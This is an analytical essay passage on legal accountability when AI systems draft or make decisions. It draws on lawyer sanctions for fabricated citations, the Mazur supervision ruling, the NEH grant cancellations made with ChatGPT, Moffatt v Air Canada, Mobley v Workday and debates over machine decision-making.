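Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American cases in the October data, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 more in about the first nine months of 2026.

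These figures do not measure how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations escaped notice. Not every entry records a punishment. Of the cases involving American lawyers, 116 are marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

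In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed their use of AI when they corrected the errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000. In England, lawyers who deliberately mislead a court risk prison, and the High Court has said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough when someone puts fake material before a court.

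The signer sometimes shares the blame with other lawyers. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for one brief but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

Lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that search real databases gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The study tested products from 2024, and current ones may do better, but some of the tools named in the 2026 cases are also sold to lawyers.

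### Mazur: how much of a case a solicitor can leave to others

Looking up citations is a small part of running a lawsuit, which also involves deciding what to claim, when to file and whether to settle. In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence to conduct litigation without authorisation. The *Mazur* case concerned how much of this work an authorised solicitor may leave to an unauthorised person.

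The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to claim unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Peter Middleton signed the document setting out the claim, although he did not hold a practising certificate (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Mazur and Stuart objected. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff could help a solicitor to conduct litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Many firms and law centres had worked on the assumption that supervised staff could do so.

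The professional body for legal executives appealed and won in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (Court of Appeal, 2026). The decision depended on the meaning of "carries on the conduct of litigation". *Mazur ruling overturned*, by the insurance broker Lockton, explains that the judges took "conduct of litigation" to mean the tasks, and "carries on" to mean directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. A solicitor can therefore carry on the conduct of litigation while somebody else performs the tasks. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* quotes the court's condition that there be "proper direction, management supervision and control". The court left the details to regulators.

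The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has issued new guidance on supervision, which Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes. A solicitor may delegate through standard procedures and case management software, so long as staff refer unusual problems upwards and she keeps track of how cases progress. The SRA would not accept an arrangement in which a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work only every few months. It generally expects a supervisor to know something about each matter, to monitor a meaningful sample of the work, or both.

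### What Mazur implies for AI

The test in *Mazur*, which was about people, is easy to apply to software. A solicitor could let an AI system draft a debt claim and propose the next step if she directs the case and controls what the system does. The SRA's guidance lets firms use AI to help with supervision as long as an authorised person remains accountable. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), adds that AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor answers for its output. By then, the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in a year, according to the Law Gazette.

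The harder case is a solicitor who is responsible in name only. Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, compares such a solicitor to a fuse, which does not direct the current and exists to fail when something goes wrong. He points out that the 2007 Act does not specify when a system stops being a solicitor's tool and starts to run the case. A paralegal who took over a case in this way might be committing an offence, but a system cannot commit one, and the solicitor who let it take over is authorised. Unless an unauthorised person is operating the system, the likely consequence is therefore professional discipline for poor supervision.

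Two features of the SRA's approach to human staff may work badly for AI. The first is sampling. Suppose a firm's system prepares 2,000 debt claims a month and gets four of them badly wrong, for example by suing the wrong person. If a solicitor checks a random 5 per cent of the claims, or 100 files, there is about an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) that she will miss all four. Her sample would reveal a common fault fairly quickly but would usually miss a rare one.

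The other is the practice of referring unusual problems to someone more senior. A paralegal often knows when a problem is beyond her and can ask for help. A firm that relies on an AI system to refer difficult cases needs evidence that the system can identify them. The draft German rules on automated decisions raise the same difficulty.

The SRA has in effect dealt with part of this by limiting what an AI system may do. In 2025 it authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover small debts. The system may not propose case law, so it cannot invent cases, and named solicitors are accountable for its work.

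### Directors who did not read the accounts

Company directors delegate far more than lawyers, and the law expects them to. Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment. She may take advice, and delegate where the company's constitution allows it, but she cannot simply vote as someone else tells her. After the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified three of its former directors. The judge held that directors who delegate must still supervise, and must understand the business well enough to do so.

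In the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the court identified a duty that directors cannot delegate at all. Centro, a property group, published accounts for 2007 that classified around A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The accounts also omitted large guarantees the group had given after the end of the financial year. Managers had prepared the accounts and a major accounting firm had audited them. The corporate regulator sued seven directors and the chief financial officer.

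Justice Middleton held that the directors had breached their duty of care. Approving the accounts was the board's own job, so each director had to read them, understand them and compare them with what he already knew about the company. The judge did not expect directors to be accountants or to repeat the audit. But these directors knew, or should have known, about the loans. When they complained about the volume of their board papers, he replied that a board can control the information it receives. The non-executive directors received no fine or ban. The chief executive had to pay A$30,000, and the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years.

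A director today might ask a language model to summarise 400 pages of board papers. Nothing in *Healey* forbids that, and a good summary might have drawn attention to the debt. But a director who approves the accounts after reading only the summary is in much the same position as the Centro directors, because she has delegated reading that the law required her to do herself.

### Can an AI system be an expert?

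Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is more lenient toward directors who rely on others. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The director is also protected when relying on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expert competence.

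An AI system probably does not qualify, because it is not a person. Delaware's general definition of "person" covers individuals and various organisations, but not software. A director could argue that she was relying on the company that supplied the system. That argument would be weak if the supplier warns customers in its terms to check the output, as suppliers often do, and if nobody there has considered her question.

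She has an easier route if the finance director uses AI to prepare a forecast and presents it to the board as his own report, because the statute protects directors who rely on an officer. But the protection has limits. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on, because he had not worked out what the company was worth and they had not asked how he had arrived at the price. Directors who never ask whether a forecast came from AI, or whether anyone has tested it, could also lose the protection.

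Perhaps directors' protection should not depend on whether they relied on a "person". A system that has forecast a retailer's sales accurately for five years may deserve more trust than a consultant with an impressive title, and testing it could count as choosing it with care. But directors can question a consultant about her assumptions, and she may lose her reputation or be sued if she is careless. It seems better to let directors treat a system's output as evidence, and to protect them fully only when a competent person has examined that output and is willing to defend it. Australian law already requires more of directors than Delaware law does. A director there who relies on an expert must assess the advice independently to benefit from the statutory presumption that the reliance was reasonable.

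### Where the model stops working

Courts can be strict with lawyers over false citations because checking them is so easy. Forey's chambers may have lacked subscriptions to legal databases, but the judges thought that this hardly mattered when she could have searched the National Archives website for free. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony. The lawyer could have compared that testimony with the trial record. The Centro directors could have compared the accounts with loans they knew about. In each case, they had a reliable source, independent of the draft, to check it against.

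Even for lawyers, more thorough checks quickly become much slower. If it takes one minute to confirm that a case exists and 15 minutes to read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument, a brief with 60 citations, like the one in *Flycatcher*, would need one hour for the first check and 15 hours for the second. Finding the important case that the system left out could take even longer, and the lawyer could not use a database to confirm that she had finished. The courts have mostly punished lawyers for failing to confirm that the cases they cited exist.

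A prediction about a person cannot be checked against a record when it is made. Suppose a recruitment system gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of leaving within a year. The manager can confirm that she has had three jobs in four years, but not that she will leave this one. If he hires her and she stays, that does not show the prediction was wrong, because three in ten candidates with her score should stay. He can form his own opinion of her, but that is a second prediction, and it may be worse.

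He could instead test the system on a sample, as the American Bar Association suggests for contract summaries. The lawyer can read any of the contracts, including those the tool has summarised badly, but an employer sees only how the people it hired performed. To learn whether the system is right about the candidates it marks down, the employer would have to hire some of them and wait a year.

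## Any tool may be used, but its user answers for the output

If nobody can check a prediction about a job candidate when it is made, the law could instead make the employer liable when it goes wrong. On this view, the law need not regulate how deployers reach their decisions, as long as it holds them responsible for the results. An employer may use an AI system, a consultant or any other means to sort applications, but she breaks the law if she ends up rejecting people because of their race.

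Much of the law already works like this. Employers answer for what their staff do at work. Under the non-delegable duty of care, a school can hire a contractor to teach swimming but stays liable if the contractor is careless.

There is also an economic argument for making deployers answer for the output. Suppose a lender's system handles 10,000 applications a month and wrongly rejects 100 of them, costing each applicant $1,000. Human review would cost $4 per application, or $40,000, and catch 60 of the mistakes. If the lender has to compensate everyone it wrongly rejects, the review saves it $60,000, so it will pay for the review without a law requiring it. If the review would catch only 30 mistakes, the lender would do better to spend the money improving the system. In either case, legislators would not have to define a competent reviewer, as California and Colorado have tried to do.

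The approach is of little use where nobody can be held liable, as with judges, who are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. It is more promising for government departments and companies, several of which have already tried and failed to blame an AI system.

### How two officials chose which grants to cancel

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 research and education grants, worth over $100 million, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH). Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support scholarship. Its chairperson awards the grants, usually after outside experts, staff and an advisory council have considered each application.

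In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden on its connection with DEI. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the president's executive office. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

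Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had not connected with DEI. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, give a reason, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

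Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT connected a whaling museum's new pavilion with DEI because the museum wanted visitors to have an "inclusive" experience. It did the same for an edition of ancient Roman laws because the work "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a series involving veterans in West Texas.

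Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects for which the stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. In early April, Fox sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

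### The grounds of the ruling

The government argued in court that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She added that lawyers caught with false citations in their briefs could have made the same excuse, but most had accepted their punishment. She held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed those answers. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. By her count, officials had flagged 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them for that reason alone.

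She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had penalised scholars for viewpoints it thought their projects expressed and for their supposed association with the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had chosen which grants to cancel by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Fox had testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black people were attacked after the Civil War, counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." She did not hold that using AI was unlawful.

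The remaining ground was that DOGE had acted ultra vires, because Congress had given the power over these grants to the NEH's chairperson, not DOGE. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

The constitutional grounds fit the view that any tool may be used. If Fox had read all the descriptions himself and reached the same conclusions, the cancellations would have been just as unconstitutional. A better model would probably have left the whaling museum alone, but it would also have been better at finding projects about Black history, which would have made the discrimination more thorough.

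The ultra vires ground fits the stricter view that the person appointed must decide, because it would have applied even if DOGE had chosen well. But it was Fox and Cavanaugh who took over McDonald's job. If McDonald had used the same prompt himself and acted on the answers, this ground would probably have failed, or at least been much harder to argue, while the constitutional grounds would have remained.

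The scholars also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasoned explanations. This claim would have tested the use of AI most directly, but McMahon did not decide it because the scholars had already won and it was unclear whether her court could hear it. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agency may cancel a grant based on a 120-character answer when neither free speech nor equality is at stake.

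In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) takes the main lesson to be that language models are tools, and advises agencies to use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. The advice is sensible, but it goes further than the ruling. McMahon used the lack of review to show that DOGE had made ChatGPT's answers its own, but did not treat it as a separate breach. Review by Fox might not have helped, since he defended several of the worst answers when lawyers questioned him.

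The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money owed under a grant may belong in a different court. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The scholarly associations have their own appeal, but ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* says it concerns closed NEH offices and programmes.

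### An airline's chatbot and a California statute

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), applied the same idea to a company. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and said so on another page of its website. Moffatt made the trip and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

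Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had provided. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but lawyers in many countries cite the case because Air Canada's defence was so bold.

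California has since banned a version of that excuse. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

If a clinic's chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and doctors later find permanent heart damage, the clinic cannot argue that the chatbot acted on its own. But it can argue that the damage was already done when he typed his question, or that nobody could have foreseen the mistake because the chatbot had handled thousands of similar messages correctly in tests. If a court accepts either argument, the man may receive no compensation.

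A deployer can therefore lose an excuse without becoming liable for every mistake. The lender in the earlier example had to compensate everyone it wrongly rejected, which made the review worth paying for. In a negligence claim, however, the deployer pays only if it was careless. Moffatt won partly because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. To decide what reasonable care is, a court has to ask how the deployer tested the system, who was watching it and whether anyone could have stopped it. The view was supposed to make these questions about supervision unnecessary.

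Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would avoid those questions. But a hospital would then have to pay for every harmful error by its diagnostic software, even if the software made fewer errors than its doctors, and would pay for the doctors' errors only when they had been careless. The hospital might therefore keep using the doctors, and more patients would be harmed.

### When the supplier is liable as well

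*Mobley v Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, suggests that the company that supplies hiring software may have to answer for it, as well as the employer that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' recruitment sites run by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

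Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. But American employment discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be one. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin reasoned that a company whose software determines who goes forward may have taken part in the decision, unlike the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer sets up to filter applicants by its own criteria. She also thought it should make no difference whether software or a person in an office did the screening.

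The agent in this argument is Workday, the company, not its software. Delegating to the company does not release the employer from responsibility, so a rejected candidate may be able to sue both.

The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, because a judge at that early stage assumes that the alleged facts are true. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday's tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged a protected group, whatever anyone intended. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, a group that Workday said could include hundreds of millions of people. The litigation was still under way in June 2026.

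Her reasoning puts suppliers in an awkward position. A supplier that advertises software that can choose the best candidates without human help is describing the delegated function that could make it an agent. If it says instead that the software only organises information, customers may doubt that it is worth buying. The result is useful for third parties because one supplier may screen candidates for thousands of employers, and a pattern that no single employer could see in its own applications may be obvious in the supplier's data.

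### Contracts that send the cost back

Suppliers try to limit this exposure by contract. Their standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it and for complying with the law, and cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Some also restrict how the output may be used. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals, in the version in force from December 2024, prohibited using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as those about jobs, credit or housing. A small landlord who asks ChatGPT to rank his applicants may therefore be in breach of contract even if he breaks no law.

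These terms do not bind the people affected, who never agreed to them and can still sue whoever the law makes liable. They divide the loss between supplier and deployer, and the deployer usually bears more of it. Suppose a chain of shops pays $60,000 a year for a screening system that turns out to discriminate, and the chain has to pay 400 applicants $5,000 each, or $2 million in total. If its contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the chain can recover at most $60,000, or 3 per cent of what it owes.

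This gives the chain a strong reason to test the system before relying on it, which supporters of user liability could welcome. But only the supplier can correct the fault, and it loses little if it doesn't. A large bank can negotiate better terms or pay for an audit, while a small shop has to accept the terms offered and may go bankrupt before it has paid the applicants. *Mobley* matters here because a supplier cannot use its contract with an employer to avoid an applicant's direct claim against it.

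The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the supplier directly liable for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and cannot exclude that liability by contract. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

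The man with heart damage would be better off under these rules than under AB 316, because he could claim against the chatbot's manufacturer without proving negligence. He would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, though the presumptions would help him if he qualified for them. The directive usually wouldn't cover the clinic unless it had substantially modified the product.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use exclusively for professional purposes, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a defective system denies someone a job, a loan or a benefit, that person therefore gets no compensation under the directive, although these are the decisions about people for which deployers most often use AI.

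### A tax office that paid without looking

A deployer that is responsible for its system's output may have to bear the consequences even when it is the victim. This happened to the Danish tax authority, SKAT, in October 2025, when the High Court in London dismissed its claim for about £1.4 billion in *SKAT v Solo Capital*. Between 2012 and 2015, SKAT had refunded dividend tax to applicants who presented themselves as foreign shareholders. It argued that the people behind the applications had deceived it into paying.

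Under English law, a claimant in deceit must show that it acted on a false statement. SKAT had paid the refunds more or less automatically if the paperwork looked complete, and had barely checked whether the applicants were entitled to the money. Mr Justice Andrew Baker held that SKAT had not shown that the alleged misrepresentations induced it to pay. It had designed a process that would pay anyone who filled in the forms properly, so it could not afterwards claim to have believed what the forms implied.

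Under *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), decided by another English judge, a person can still make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine if its owner has set it up to treat a transaction differently depending on the information it receives. A system that checked each applicant's shareholding and refused those without one would presumably meet that test. The Solo ruling is also little guide to whether the scheme was honest. A Danish court had already sentenced Solo's founder, Sanjay Shah, to 12 years in prison for fraud.

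In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax office escaped the consequences of its letter because nobody had decided to waive the interest. SKAT, by contrast, paid without anyone thinking about it, and could not recover the money from the defendants because without reliance there was no deceit. SKAT's result fits better with the view that deployers answer for their systems. An organisation that saves money by removing human attention from a process should also bear the risk that nobody will notice when something is wrong.

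### People who never find out

The main objection to relying on liability is that it applies only after the harm is done and depends on the victim to make a claim. Reviewing applications was worthwhile for the lender in the example because everyone it wrongly rejected received compensation. If only one in ten did, the 60 mistakes that the review would prevent would cost the lender $6,000 instead of $60,000, and it would not spend $40,000 to avoid them. The review pays for itself only if at least two in three victims recover their losses. Hardly any real compensation system comes close to that, and most people refused a loan don't know whether the refusal was a mistake.

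The successful claimants in this section were unusually well placed, and an applicant with one rejection email and no lawyer would not have got as far. Moffatt knew exactly what the chatbot had told him and had kept a screenshot. Mobley noticed a pattern because he had received more than 100 rejections. The humanities scholars had the support of national associations and law firms, and even they learned about ChatGPT only because a judge forced the government to disclose it. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more after Judge McMahon ordered a fuller search.

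Compensation can also come too late. Lee Jasperse, one of the scholars, lost a fellowship that depended on an NEH grant, and others had taken leave from their jobs to work on their projects. The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations.

Supporters of liability can reply that this is an argument for better enforcement, not for supervising every decision. If one victim in ten makes a claim, a court could in theory award each claimant ten times the loss, and the lender would again face a bill of $60,000 for those 60 mistakes. But nobody knows how many victims never claim, and courts rarely calculate damages this way. Collective claims are more realistic. McMahon certified the humanities case as a class action, so her order protects grant holders who never sued. Legislators can also make deployers tell people that a system was involved, or require them to prove that they used it properly,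 as California's SB 947 does for employers that discipline staff.

AI systems may make some wrongs easier to prove. An official who dislikes research on Black history will seldom write that down, but Fox's spreadsheets contained ChatGPT's reasons for its decision on each grant. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. But the officials also exchanged messages on the app Signal, which deleted them automatically, although Cavanaugh testified that he had emailed some of the same material. A system's records help a claimant only if the deployer has to keep them and hand them over.

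This reply is persuasive for discrimination, where a court can compare how a system treats different groups. But accepting it means giving up part of the original claim, because duties to notify people, keep records and disclose them are rules about how deployers make decisions. These duties are less demanding than having a person review each case, but they apply before anyone has been harmed.

The reply does not help people whom a system treats badly but lawfully. In most of the United States, a private employer may reject a candidate for a foolish reason, as long as it is not a prohibited one such as race or age. If a system misreads a gap in a woman's CV and ranks her last, the employer may have nothing to answer for. Supporters of this view would point out that she would have had no claim against a careless manager either. That is true, but a careless manager affects only one firm's applicants,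 while a widely used system could repeat the mistake at every firm she applies to.

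## The case for letting the machine decide

People who would let machines decide argue that AI systems should be compared with a real official who has two dozen files to finish by the evening. In their view, critics instead compare the systems with an ideal official who reads every page and has no prejudices. A woman whom a system marks down for a gap in her CV, for example, might have done no better with a tired manager.

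Human officials can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. The strict view entitles an applicant to the judgment of the person appointed, but in Miami the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

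Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* traces errors and bias in government to well-documented flaws in how people think, both alone and in groups. Experts have these flaws too. Coglianese's *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023) gives the example of the US Veterans Administration, which adopted an AI system to predict which veterans were at risk of suicide because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists. People are also slow, and some benefits claimants wait years for a decision. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association. The kind of AI decision-maker she is working on would make mistakes, but it would always have enough time for its cases.

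If an AI system would make fewer mistakes than a person about the same applicants, a rule that reserves the decision for a person means more of them are wrongly refused. This is a serious objection to the principle of non-delegation, which is supposed to protect those applicants.

### Setting the objective instead of making the decision

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that American law already has room for automated government. Its non-delegation doctrine mainly limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to agencies. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if "the public interest" is clear enough for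 a court, a goal precise enough for a computer must also be clear enough.

Coglianese and Lehr then ask whether power may be delegated to a machine. The Supreme Court has objected strongly to giving lawmaking power to private companies, but they think this is because companies pursue their own interests. An algorithm is built to optimize for a goal that officials set, and officials can reject its output or switch it off. They compare it to a measuring instrument, such as the thermometer an official uses to check how a company stores its fish. The official delegates no power to the thermometer. Similarly, when the Federal Communications Commission wrote rules on who could own radio stations, it relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local audiences. A court found no improper delegation because the Commission still decided what served the public interest.

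The same reasoning applies to sub-delegation, the issue closest to the Latin maxim. When a statute gives a power to "the Secretary", she may rely on instruments and staff because she can overrule them. Coglianese and Lehr see no reason to treat an algorithm differently.

Coglianese and Lehr rely on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) for their argument about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The Supreme Court there told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the cost to the government. Suppose officials wrongly stop 8 in every 100 disability payments they review, and a tested system wrongly stops 3. The agency could argue that the system protects claimants better than the process it replaces, and costs less. A claimant could reply that the system followed by a hearing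 would do better still. Coglianese and Lehr concede that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) might rule out automated decisions to end welfare payments, because it entitles recipients to appear in person before the official who decides.

Coglianese thinks an American agency could meet its duty to give reasons by describing the algorithm's type and objective and showing that, in tests, it met that objective at least as well as the old process did. That account would be too general to satisfy the French Constitutional Council.

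The argument works well for decisions such as where to send pipeline inspectors, which some agencies have made at random, but the thermometer is a poor model for most decisions about people. Everyone agrees on what temperature is, and one thermometer can be checked against another. No instrument can establish whether the man with depression and diabetes is "vulnerable", so the council could test its score only against officers' judgment or an outcome someone has chosen as a proxy for vulnerability. Whoever writes the objective function must also decide how much weight to give each consideration in the statute, as head office did in the student grant example. Coglianese and Lehr accept that people must make such choices, and suggest that courts might look harder at a system if only junior staff made them. The official who asked ChatGPT about humanities grants would fail even their test, because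 he never defined what he was looking for.

In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer, under the *Chevron* doctrine, to an agency that read an unclear statute as permitting automation. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves whether a statute's reference to "the Secretary" permits automation.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the best-known argument that people have no general right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay by Coglianese, reviews his reasons. Huq doubts that machines are harder to understand than people, since officials often give no reasons for what they do, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also thinks a claimant's dignity may suffer more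 when she is judged by a hurried and powerful stranger, who may dislike her, than when she is judged by an impersonal system.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a system calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of missing a court date, about 30 per cent should miss it. Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality. If a government system is flawed, he thinks people are entitled to a better system rather than a human reviewer.

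He also argues that human appeals can make things worse. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that mostly wealthy parents object to their children's low grades, including correct ones. Suppose a system grades 10,000 pupils and gets 500 wrong. Of the 1,100 pupils who appeal, 100 have grades that are too low and 1,000 have the grades they deserve. Human reviewers correct 80 of the low grades but mistakenly raise 150 of the correct ones. The number of wrong grades rises from 500 to 570, and the new mistakes favour families confident enough to complain.

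This is a good argument for checking how a system performs overall. It is less convincing as a reason to refuse the appeals, because 80 pupils got the grades they deserved only by appealing. Calibration describes how a system performs across many people, so a system can meet Huq's standard and still be wrong about a particular pupil. Under that standard, she would have no grounds for complaint. She also could not enforce the right on her own, because she sees only her own grade, not all 10,000.

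Coglianese expects people eventually to demand a right to machine decisions where machines do better. In June 2023 Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, told the Law Society of Scotland that parties to commercial and compensation disputes might come to trust machine decisions sooner than many people expect. But he doubted that anyone would accept them on intensely personal matters such as a child's welfare. He wanted parties to know when a machine had decided their case and always to be able to appeal to a human judge.

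The evidence on acceptance is thin. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who do not. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trusted it were also more likely to start using it. These professionals are also not the litigants whose confidence Vos had in mind.

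### An AI arbitrator that both sides must choose

The association has put the idea into practice with its AI arbitrator, which it launched in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that can be settled on documents alone. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, an overview for users, a case runs as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitration.
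2. They submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system produces an overview of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the system's summaries of the key issues, then gives feedback on its analysis of each one.
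5. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

The National Law Review reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the restriction to documents keeps out cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

Consent does much to answer the strict view. If both parties agree that a system will analyse the case and draft the award, the arbitrator is doing what they appointed him to do, which was not true in *ARIHQ*. By contrast, someone whose benefits claim goes through an automated system has usually chosen neither the system nor the official. The arbitrator's sign-off also makes a person answerable for the result. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that the award "remains the human arbitrator's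 award" and that he is responsible for catching the system's mistakes. But the parties to an AI arbitration never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

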